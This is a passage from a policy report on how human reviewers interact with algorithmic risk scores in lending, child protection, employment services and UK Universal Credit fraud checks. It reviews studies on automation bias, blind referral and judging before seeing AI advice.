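Chen and colleagues also compared loans and found that officers did better when their notes contained information from the meeting, such as an explanation for an odd cash flow or a relative's promise of support. Officers did worse when they came from the same home town as the borrower, or had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, probably because they were tired. The company assigned applications to officers at random, so the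 home-town result is unlikely to reflect officers choosing their borrowers.

In July 2024 the company began explicitly considering the quality of approved loans when it evaluated its officers. This improved the officers' motives but not their judgment. Afterwards, information from the meetings added more value, and conflicts of interest such as home-town ties did less damage, but the losses linked to tiredness and distrust of the AI grew.

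Officers also did worse with borrowers who had loans from several other institutions, which makes a file more complicated. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a randomised experiment on car loans. People and an algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. Overall, loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those underwritten by people.

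That is a problem for lenders who send their most difficult applications to staff. The finding can be reconciled with Costello and colleagues' results because the cases are difficult in different ways. A supplier who knows a customer with no public accounts can fill in the missing data. An underwriter assessing a car buyer with a long and complicated credit history has to combine many pieces of information that the algorithm already has, and algorithms are usually better at that. Before giving a person an application with a borderline score, a lender would do well to ask what new information that person could find.

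Reviewers may also be able to spot an AI's mistakes from its output. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Disagreement was most useful when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, as it would if it recommended refusing a loan but listed mostly favourable facts.

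In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. Evaluators and the algorithm working together reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Lu also stresses that the algorithm was already very accurate, and that evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore be a poor substitute for giving them something specific to check.

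### Whether an alert makes lenders search harder

None of these experiments tested fraud or money-laundering alerts, so they can't show whether an alert leads bank staff to search more than they should. The closest evidence, on credit scores, suggests the opposite effect.

Paravisini and Schoar ran a randomised experiment in eight BancaMia branches. A committee normally discussed the information a loan officer had gathered about a small business, then set the terms of a loan. If it couldn't decide, it could refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information. The researchers added a credit score to randomly chosen applications. The score was based entirely on information already in the file.

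Committees failed to decide 11% of applications when they had no score, and that share fell by about 4.6 percentage points when they had one. Referrals to managers roughly halved, and requests for more information fell from about 6% of applications to under 5%. Committees also spent longer on applications with scores, but the increase was clear only in a group that had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score. That extra step may itself have taken time.

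The score seems to have made committees examine the existing file more carefully and look for new facts less often. In the group that made provisional decisions first, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before anyone saw the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that committees worked harder mainly because they knew a score was coming. Default rates also fell in the branches that used scores, compared with similar branches that didn't, so the committees did not appear to be reviewing applications carelessly.

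A fraud alert might well have a different effect. BancaMia's score summarised the risk of every applicant it covered, whereas an alert singles someone out as a suspect. An analyst may also keep investigating for fear of being blamed if they clear an alert that turns out to be right.

Some lenders' rules include a more intensive check. *Out of Balance?* describes one lender whose guidelines use an applicant's risk score to recommend either a video call or a face-to-face meeting. As with the Dutch tax administration's monitoring list, the system prompts the extra scrutiny before any employee becomes suspicious.

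Some banks already hold data they could use to test the effect of alerts. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* uses timestamps to measure how long loan officers at a large Chinese bank spent on each of about 146,000 applications. A bank with such records could run the test suggested earlier for benefit caseworkers by hiding the alert on a random sample of the applications that trigger one. It would need another safeguard against fraud while the alerts were hidden.

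### How lending differs from benefits

Discretion in lending can help borrowers who look worse in the data than they really are, such as a builder with irregular income but a full order book, or a shop owner with an innocent explanation for a lawsuit. But reviewers also respond to irrelevant things, such as a shared home town or an approaching holiday.

Reviewers' useful knowledge can be hard to distinguish from inconsistency. When several suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment adjusted the same customer's limit in the same month, their adjustments varied widely. The researchers took this as a sign that each supplier had its own information, but suppliers who were guessing would also have disagreed. Only the later improvement in payments suggests that the suppliers knew something.

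Lenders have a financial reason to avoid wrongful refusals, since each one loses a customer who would have repaid. A benefit agency, by contrast, saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, at least until the claimant appeals. Even in lending, though, the most profitable decision isn't always the most accurate one. A supplier may give credit to a bad risk to win a sale, and a loan officer may approve a doubtful loan to meet a target.

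Lenders also make many small decisions, which limits how much review is worthwhile. In October 2010 BancaMia issued 20,119 loans that averaged less than $1,300, and its committees spent under five minutes on a typical application. A long investigation could easily cost more than such a loan would earn. If an application looks suspicious, the cheapest response may be to refuse it without checking whether the suspicion is true. A false fraud alert might then harm an innocent applicant even though nobody searched too hard. A benefit agency can't properly refuse a claim without checking, because it owes the money to anyone entitled to it.

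A refused borrower can try another lender, while a benefit claimant usually can't apply elsewhere. This makes a single lender's mistake less serious only if other lenders judge the borrower differently. In the trade credit experiment, all the suppliers saw the same score for the same customer. If the model undervalued a firm, the firm would look like a bad risk to all of them, and its best chance of getting credit would be a supplier who knew it well enough to move the slider.

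## Choosing which cases a person should decide

Suppliers and loan officers who improved on a model mostly did so by using information the model lacked. The best field evidence that public officials can do the same comes from child protection, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They decide in minutes with little information, so their task is more like a first look at a flagged benefit claim than a final decision on it.

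### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* describes a trial covering 4,681 children that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed new reports and chose roughly 30% of them to investigate. For randomly selected households, the team could also look up a risk score.

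As in Allegheny County, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%. The model drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard. The workers got no explanation of the score and could ignore it. Their notes show that they looked it up in at least 73% of cases.

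Grimon and Mills then checked the children's hospital records, which, unlike removals from home, are not the agency's own decisions. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, though the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care. The tool probably protected some children, but the 21% estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

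The workers achieved this by picking different children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated no more families with the tool than without it, and in both cases they investigated children at about the same rate whatever the score. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it didn't. The children the teams did not investigate also seem to have come to less harm afterwards when the team had the tool.

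Workers can have good reasons not to investigate a high-scoring child. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little. The score predicted risk, but workers had to judge whether a visit would help. Similarly, a benefit agency may have little reason to check a claim that is likely to be wrong if the check would never find the error.

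Grimon and Mills suggest that the score may have helped even teams that didn't follow it by summarising the family's history, which left them more time to consider what had changed. Teams with the tool wrote more often about siblings and custody, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, which fits this account. But the tool may also have worked partly by reminding teams to think about the family's history, whatever number it displayed.

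### Whether the model could have decided alone

The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't, so it is evidence that the score helped the workers, not that the workers improved on the score. To test whether they did, the county would have needed a group of cases in which the model decided alone, and state law ruled this out. The law requires the county to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids it to investigate allegations that would not amount to abuse or neglect.

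Grimon and Mills simulated the missing group instead. They took the children whose teams had no score and supposed that the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. Where this rule matched the workers' decision, the outcome was already known. Where the workers had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, an assumption that favours the model. Where the rule would have added an investigation, they subtracted a hypothetical benefit from the harm the child had suffered, and tried a range of values for that benefit.

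With realistic values, workers with the score still did slightly better than the model alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together do better than either alone. The simulation supports the weaker claim that automation would probably not have done better, even under generous assumptions.

The study also found that a mandatory investigation at the highest score, 20, would have helped workers who couldn't see the score but added little for those who could. Among children who scored 20 and whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers didn't have the tool, and 0.1 above when they did.

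### When the displayed score was wrong

Allegheny County, where Kawakami and colleagues interviewed hotline workers, introduced its tool in August 2016. For more than two years, a technical fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so a parent's record could be left out of the calculation. Many displayed scores were slightly wrong, and a few were badly wrong. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they could still open the correct records.

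*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the model would have produced from correct data. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated families who belonged in the model's top band but had a displayed score more than 12 points too low about as often as families the tool had correctly placed in that band.

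Staff were much worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. The tool marked the highest-risk reports for investigation unless a supervisor agreed to drop them. Staff investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake. Lower down the scale, an inflated score hardly changed their decisions. After allowing for differences between reports, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that reports scored too low were 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated than correctly scored reports with the same score, while reports scored too high were only about 4 points less likely.

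The 57% is not an error rate, because a family with a correct score of 16 may well need a visit. A worker who never looked at the score would also have seemed to correct it. But the workers as a group did not ignore the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the families who belonged in the top band, up from 58%.

An inflated score is the closest thing in these studies to a false fraud flag, so the imbalance suggests that people reviewing fraud checks may miss false flags. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff were more afraid of missing a child in danger than of visiting a family unnecessarily, and that inflated scores may be harder to spot. The second explanation is plausible, because a worker could spot a score that was too low by finding in the file the history that the fault had left out, but a file seldom contains a document that rules out a high risk.

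Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear difference between senior and junior screeners in how well they compensated for wrong scores. The study compared 11 senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool existed, with 16 who had started afterwards. For a report with an average score, the senior staff were about 6 percentage points more likely to recommend an investigation. Their decisions also followed the score a little less closely. Each extra point on the scale went with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in their chance of investigating, compared with 1.1 points for junior staff. The lack of a clear difference in compensating for wrong scores is mildly reassuring for agencies that worry about recruits who have never worked without a model, but 27 people are a small sample, and the study doesn't show which group made better decisions.

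### Overrides and racial disparities

Before Allegheny County had the tool, its staff investigated reports about Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports about white children. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) estimates that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where investigation had become the default for all children. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the development of the Colorado tool.

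The staff also seem to have narrowed a gap that the tool would have created. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that the difference between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points if the county had always followed the tool's recommendations, compared with 9 points when workers made the decisions. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the county never ran the automated policy, and the data come from the period of the technical fault, which affected reports about Black and white children differently.

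The two results are compatible because the tool made workers more consistent, especially about serious cases, while workers discounted scores they thought gave too much weight to a family's past. The Dutch student grant checks showed that human discretion does not always have this effect.

A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, but that the workers were aiming at different outcomes. Rittenhouse and colleagues report fewer unnecessary investigations and fewer missed cases for both groups of children, but they judge this by later removals from home, not by independent evidence of harm such as hospital records.

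### Workers who explained the score away

If workers add most when they have other information, they also need to recognise when the score should change their minds. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Some teams had a score, which they looked up after reaching an initial view.

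When a score matched the team's opinion, workers noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Workers found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score differed from their opinion, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to old events, or could not take into account that a family was already seeing a counsellor.

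Some of these reasons were good, since the model had no information about the current report. But workers also wrongly thought it used parents' criminal records. A team that examines scores only when it disagrees with them will catch some of the model's mistakes but very few of its own.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had meant to drop a report but had somebody look into it because the score was high. The researchers also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that the scores had little influence. This is weak support, because there was no such link in Grimon and Mills's trial either, and the workers' choices still improved. The transcripts are better evidence, though they come from soon after the tool arrived, when workers had little idea how it produced its scores. A team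 that has already made up its mind may also be harder to persuade.

A score can also change behaviour in an unintended direction. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg with 86 employment caseworkers and 3,183 people who had recently lost their jobs. A model predicted how long each person would be out of work, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their clients. The service hoped caseworkers would give more help to those at risk of long unemployment.

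Caseworkers who saw the model's predictions became more likely to arrange an early second meeting with clients whom the model expected to find work quickly, and these clients left unemployment sooner. Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers were protecting themselves from blame. Supervisors monitored how long clients stayed unemployed, and if a client was predicted to find work quickly but didn't, the caseworker would appear to have failed. Without a prediction, caseworkers did not favour the clients they themselves expected to do well, so this was not simply a habit of picking easy cases. The explanation is less certain than the effect because the experiment varied the predictions but not the supervision.

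A benefit reviewer who feared blame for clearing a high-scoring claim would likewise have a reason to keep searching the file.

### What these workers had

The child protection workers had information that the model lacked, including the allegation, who had made it and often what had happened since the last visit. They had also been trained in what the tool was for, and the Colorado trainers used examples to show why nobody should decide on the score alone. They could largely choose whether to use the score, although Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the highest-risk reports. Workers could also spot at least some of the errors by comparing a low score with a thick file.

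Fribourg's caseworkers had most of these advantages. They met their clients, supplied some of the model's inputs and kept full discretion. The prediction still led them to put effort into the wrong people, so reviewers' knowledge and freedom are not enough if they have incentives to do something else.

Many fraud reviewers are in a weaker position because they see only the data the model used and a score without reasons. An agency should not expect results like Colorado's unless it gives reviewers time to contact claimants.

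### Four arrangements

An agency can divide the work between a model and its staff in four basic ways.

| Arrangement | Suits cases where | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | Its errors are rare and easy to reverse | Nobody notices when its data are wrong |
| A person decides alone | The model knows little that matters | Different staff treat similar cases differently |
| A person decides with the score | The person knows things the model doesn't and can spot its errors | The person agrees too readily, or explains the score away |
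| The model decides when confident and a person decides the rest | The agency has measured how accurate both are | Confident mistakes never reach a person |

The Colorado trial supports using the third arrangement to choose whom to investigate. The car-loan experiment described earlier supports using the first for complicated files when everything relevant is already in the data. Michigan's false fraud accusations show the harm the first can cause when errors are common and serious.

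An agency can use different arrangements for different outcomes. Mistakenly refusing a claim can leave a family unable to pay its rent, which is worse than the state losing some money on a mistaken approval. The Dutch tax authorities approved low-scoring childcare claims automatically and sent high-scoring ones to an official. This would have been a sensible division if they had kept paying families until the official had reviewed the claim.

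### Dividing cases by measured accuracy

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a way to choose between these arrangements by measuring how accurate the model and the staff are. The agency first checks that the model's probabilities are accurate, so that about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely to be valid are valid. It then gives staff a sample of cases with known answers and records how often they are right at each level of the model's prediction. Each kind of case goes to the staff or the model, whichever decides it more accurately. The agency doesn't need to know why its staff make mistakes, because their measured accuracy already reflects any overconfidence or lack of effort.

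Suppose an agency tests 1,000 claims and counts the correct decisions. The figures are invented.

| Model's prediction | Claims | Model alone | Person alone | Person with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably valid | 600 | 582 | 540 | 570 |
| Unsure | 300 | 180 | 240 | 243 |
| Probably invalid | 100 | 95 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 1,000 | 857 | 868 | 906 |

The best single arrangement is for staff to decide all 1,000 claims with the score, which gives 906 correct decisions. The agency does better if the model decides the 700 claims where its confidence is high and staff decide the other 300 with the score. That gives 582 + 243 + 95 = 920 correct decisions, and staff read 300 files instead of 1,000.

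Showing staff the score adds only three correct decisions among the 300 uncertain claims. Agarwal and colleagues found much the same when they tested the method on people checking facts online. The best policy automated the cases where the model was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, and showing those people the prediction brought almost no further benefit. Douglas County's workers likewise saw no use for a score of 12. The Colorado teams did benefit most in cases where the workers were uncertain, but the model was not necessarily uncertain in those cases.

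The method requires known answers, and many public decisions don't have them. In child protection, the model predicts which children will be removed from their homes, while the workers try to prevent harm, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. A benefit agency could pay for an independent and thorough check of a few hundred claims, but if officials disagree about whether two people are living as a couple, the check will only record one side's opinion. If the agency uses its reviewers' past decisions as the answers, it will measure how well the model imitates the reviewers.

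High-confidence scores can also be wrong. A fault in Allegheny's tool gave some high-risk families very low scores, but workers opened the files and investigated anyway. If a policy had automatically closed low-scoring reports, nobody would have opened those files. The measurements in the table would not reveal such a fault if it began after the test. Staff judgment may also change once they see only difficult cases and have no easy ones to compare them with.

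Counting correct decisions treats every error alike, which can lead to the wrong choice of who should decide. The model refuses all 100 claims in the last group, of which 95 are invalid and five are valid. Suppose staff who see the score refuse two valid claims and pay five invalid ones. They make seven errors to the model's five, but they wrongly refuse three fewer people. If the agency thinks a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the model's errors count as 25 and the staff's as 15, so a person should decide these claims.

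Where the law requires a person to make every refusal, the agency has no choice about this group. In the example, complying would reduce correct decisions from 920 to 918 and add 100 files to the staff's work. The agency can still use the calculation to see how the required review affects accuracy and workload, and whether reviewers prevent any wrongful refusals.

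## Deciding what the reviewer is shown, and when

An agency that has a person check flagged cases must decide whether to show that person only that a model flagged the case, the score as well, or also the facts that raised the score. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit got scores without reasons, DUO's staff could see the characteristics behind each score, and the investigators in Colorado saw no scores.

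The agency can also mix randomly chosen control cases in with the flagged ones, so reviewers can't assume that the model flagged every file they receive. The agency can require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see any advice.

For Universal Credit advances, DWP mixes in control cases and uses blind referral, sending each case for review without telling the reviewer its score or that a model selected it. DWP has published enough about the results to show the effect of this approach.

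### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP used to require claimants to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. After it began accepting applications online, auditors counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP introduced the model in 2021 as one of several new controls.

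The employee who reviews a high-risk request doesn't see a risk rating and isn't told that a model referred it. The same employees also review a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. DWP says that mixing the two protects against human bias. Reviewing the low-risk requests also shows how much fraud the model misses. When the reviewer approves a high-risk request, the claimant typically gets the money a day later than someone whose request no fraud control flagged. A refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

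According to DWP, reviewers in 2024-25 refused high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. This figure is more believable because the reviewers weren't told which requests were high-risk. When staff know which files are flagged, they may search those files harder and find more problems, so even uninformative flags can seem to work. DWP's reviewers couldn't have done that unless they could tell the high-risk requests from the rest.

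DWP describes the sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This can't mean half of each, because the fraud rate in such a sample would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, and the ratio could hardly exceed 2. DWP presumably sampled the same fraction of each group or reweighted the results.

A ratio of 2.9 also doesn't show what share of flags are right. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, or at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of the model's flags would be right, and if 1% were fraudulent, about 3% would be. So most of the people it flags are probably innocent. The invented model does better, because its flags are right about five times as often as a random pick.

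The savings are small. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, put them at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 high-risk requests that employees rejected, or at most about £710 per request. Trendall points out that the rejections amount to less than 0.2% of advances a year, and that DWP would not say whether the savings exceed what it has spent on the model. DWP also withholds the number of referrals, so the share of reviewed requests that employees rejected is unknown.

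Schofield argues that DWP's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud indirectly. That may be true, but he also told MPs that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. The control cases look like a start on such a programme, although the sample may be too small or the review too light to measure this.

### Who gets referred

DWP compared how often the model referred people in different groups, and how often those referrals ended in a refusal. The table shows each rate relative to the rate for claimants aged 35 to 44 or, in the last row, for UK nationals.

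| Group | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The oldest group made only 0.1% of the requests, because people of that age can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from an older benefit. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying, because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44 and reviewers found much less wrong with their requests.

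Reviewers refused about the same share of referrals from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals, so non-UK nationals were also about 2.3 times as likely to be referred and then cleared. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment, partly because a person makes every decision, but it promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It could not test for disparities by sex or race because too few referred claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

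These figures predate the retraining and the later assessment that DWP sent to MPs in July 2026. That assessment appears in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, looked into the nationality disparity and closed the matter in August 2026. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP had shown the watchdog that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. But a model can treat nationalities differently without using nationality, as DUO's profile did. The IMA was concerned only with European citizens, whereas DWP's figure covers all non-UK nationals, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

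### What blind referral can and cannot prevent

Because blind referral hides the score from reviewers, they can't defer to it, treat a 0.95 as proof, invent reasons for a high number, or trust the score more when it fits a stereotype. Those are the main ways a displayed score could lead to automation bias, so the design deals with that problem fairly well.

It does less to reduce over-search. DWP pays many advances automatically on the day of the request, so an employee who receives one to review can easily guess that something about it looked suspicious. Control cases make that guess only slightly less reliable. The Dutch unemployment agency, UWV, uses a model to look for applicants who may have lost their jobs through their own fault. According to its *Risk scan of Negligent Unemployment*, the agency adds randomly chosen applications to the model's selection, at a stated 30%, and staff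 can't tell which are which.

If the invented agency did the same, drawing 30% of the files in its queue at random from claims the model had not flagged, it would add 493 claims to the 1,150 flagged ones. About seven of the 493 would be wrong, so the share of wrong claims in the queue would fall from 16% to 11%. A reviewer who thought every file in the queue was suspect would be only slightly more mistaken than before.

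Including control cases also exposes people whom nobody had suspected to spurious findings. Of the 493 extra claims, 486 would be correct, and five checks on each of those would produce about 47 such findings. The agency can't avoid this by checking control cases more lightly, because the comparison depends on treating both kinds of file alike. The better reason to include control cases is that they let the agency measure its reviewers' performance.

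Hiding the score does not hide the claimant's name, so a reviewer who is harsher on people with foreign names can still act on that bias. If DWP's reviewers were harsher on non-UK nationals, some of the refusals that make the model look equally accurate for UK and non-UK nationals would be mistakes, and no one could tell from the published figures.

The most serious drawback is that reviewers can't challenge a model they don't know is there. Hotline workers in Allegheny County compensated for a technical fault because they could compare a low score with a long case file. A DWP employee who repeatedly cleared referrals of people in their sixties would have no reason to suspect that a model kept making the same mistake. DWP found that pattern through a statistical analysis of a year's requests.

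It is also hard to keep the model's existence secret, because DWP has described the model and its blind referrals on a public website. UWV's arrangement seems more robust, because its staff can know that a model exists and that some of their files are picked at random, and still not know why they were given a particular file.

### Showing a flag, its reasons or its score

The wording of an AI's advice affects how much people defer to it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Some of them got advice from a biased AI. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that the AI swayed people strongly when its advice was an instruction. When it only flagged a risk of violence, they kept to their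 original, unbiased decisions.

"Check declared wages" is therefore probably a safer label than "refuse" or "likely fraud". But these participants had to choose a response, whereas a benefit reviewer's job is to look for problems. A plain flag might prompt the reviewer to search longer even if it doesn't change their opinion.

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons often makes them rely on it too much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI's answers to tutors and members of the public making decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference, but a written justification significantly increased over-reliance. With the justification alone, the tutors were no longer significantly better than the public at resisting wrong answers.

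The difference between highlighting and argument fits an older explanation, from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), that people check an AI's answer when checking is worth the effort. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A reviewer can quickly compare two wage figures, but a paragraph on why the claimant's circumstances suggest an undeclared partner takes longer to check and may be more persuasive.

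That would also explain why reasons helped the loan evaluators in Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment, who could check them against the algorithm's recommendation.

Reviewers may not know what a score or confidence label means. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people use qualitative advice from an opaque algorithm. Participants did not seem to give the advice a fixed weight as evidence. They tended to stay near their first opinion, to a degree that depended on their confidence, and they responded differently depending on whether the advice agreed with that opinion. An agency that displays "high risk" therefore leaves each reviewer to decide how much weight to give the label.

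Displaying the precision, for example "about 16 in 100 claims with this flag turn out to be wrong", would be more informative. This would correct the mistake of reading a detection rate as a precision, but it might not change what reviewers do. The fingerprint examiners responded to the order of the list but not to the scores. If an agency hides the score but sorts the queue by it, reviewers may infer nearly as much from the order.

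Warnings are easy to give, but there is only weak evidence that they work. Explaining automation bias to the students in Skitka's study only partly protected them from it, and a biased AI still swayed the professionals whom the Joint Research Centre had warned. A warning relies on people resisting an influence they may not notice, so it is best used to supplement another safeguard.

### Judging before seeing the advice

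Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a recommendation, for instance by making them wait for it or answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that three such designs reduced over-reliance on a wrong AI more than simple explanations did. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

In a recent experiment, people who judged a case before seeing the AI's recommendation were much less susceptible to misleading advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who were randomly assigned to three groups. One group judged each classroom scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Participants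 in the AI groups judged 12 scenarios, half of them with misleading advice, and picked both a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a quiet pupil took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement, much as a suspicious caseworker might read the monthly £150 as rent.

When the advice was misleading, making a judgment before seeing it raised the odds of a fully correct answer by a factor of 1.9. If people who saw the advice first got 40% of answers fully correct, those who judged first would get about 56%. Judging first also cut the odds of copying the misleading recommendation in full by 60%.

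When the advice was good, the group that judged before seeing it had about 18% lower odds of a correct answer. That difference could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds to a 13% increase. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* notes the same risk in earlier work, where forcing people to think made them reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

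Whether reviewers should judge the case before seeing the advice depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose judging first raises accuracy from 40% to 56% when the advice is wrong, and lowers it from 70% to 66% when the advice is right. Judging first then improves overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of the recommendations are wrong. A good diagnostic aid would be wrong less often than that. The invented agency's flags are wrong 84% of the time, so if its reviewers behaved like these trainees, judging first would help them a great deal. The starting percentages are made up, and the trainees judged written scenarios with answers chosen by experts, so the calculation is a guide only to the direction of the effect, not its size.

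Other experiments are less encouraging. The doctors who classified heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer resisted its errors no better than the other doctors. *AI Watchdog* cites a test in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, mentions findings that forcing can make automation bias worse.

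The psychiatric task resembles fraud review more than the classroom scenarios do, since it also involves predicting something about a person from incomplete records. Yan's trainees had enough information to reach the right answer. Perhaps judging first works mainly when people can reach a sound judgement unaided, because someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer the guess to the machine's answer. If so, having reviewers judge first helps more when the agency gives them documents that can settle the question.

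Reviewers also have to tolerate the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a common trade-off in this research, in which stricter designs improve decisions but people find the system harder to use. A reviewer with a quota could meet the requirement by typing "no concerns" and waiting for the score. BancaMia's loan committees had a better experience because they made up their minds without waiting for the score.

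### Who needs to know about the model

Hiding the model's role protects the reviewer's judgement but makes the decision harder to explain or contest. A reviewer who doesn't know that a model picked the case can't tell the claimant or meet a legal duty to understand the system. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argues in Trendall's article that to exercise their rights, people need to know when an automated tool plays a part in a decision about them.

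Not knowing why a case was selected may matter little for a single refusal. A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal on the facts, and if the facts don't justify the refusal, it is wrong however the case was chosen. But a claimant who suspects that DWP keeps checking people like them needs to know how cases are selected, and neither the claimant nor the reviewer has that information.

Even MPs find it hard to get figures on AI referrals. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister gave no referral figures and answered that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with DWP's description of the advances model only if an employee's check before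 payment doesn't count as a fraud investigation.

The question will soon affect more people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that DWP is testing another model, to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. DWP wants to keep some of the criteria confidential so that people can't evade the checks. That is a fair reason not to publish the risk factors, but a weaker reason to withhold them from the employee who decides the case, who already handles confidential records.

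To protect the reviewer's judgement, the flag needs to be hidden only until the reviewer has made one, because showing it afterwards carries much less risk.

### Blind assessment, then disclosure

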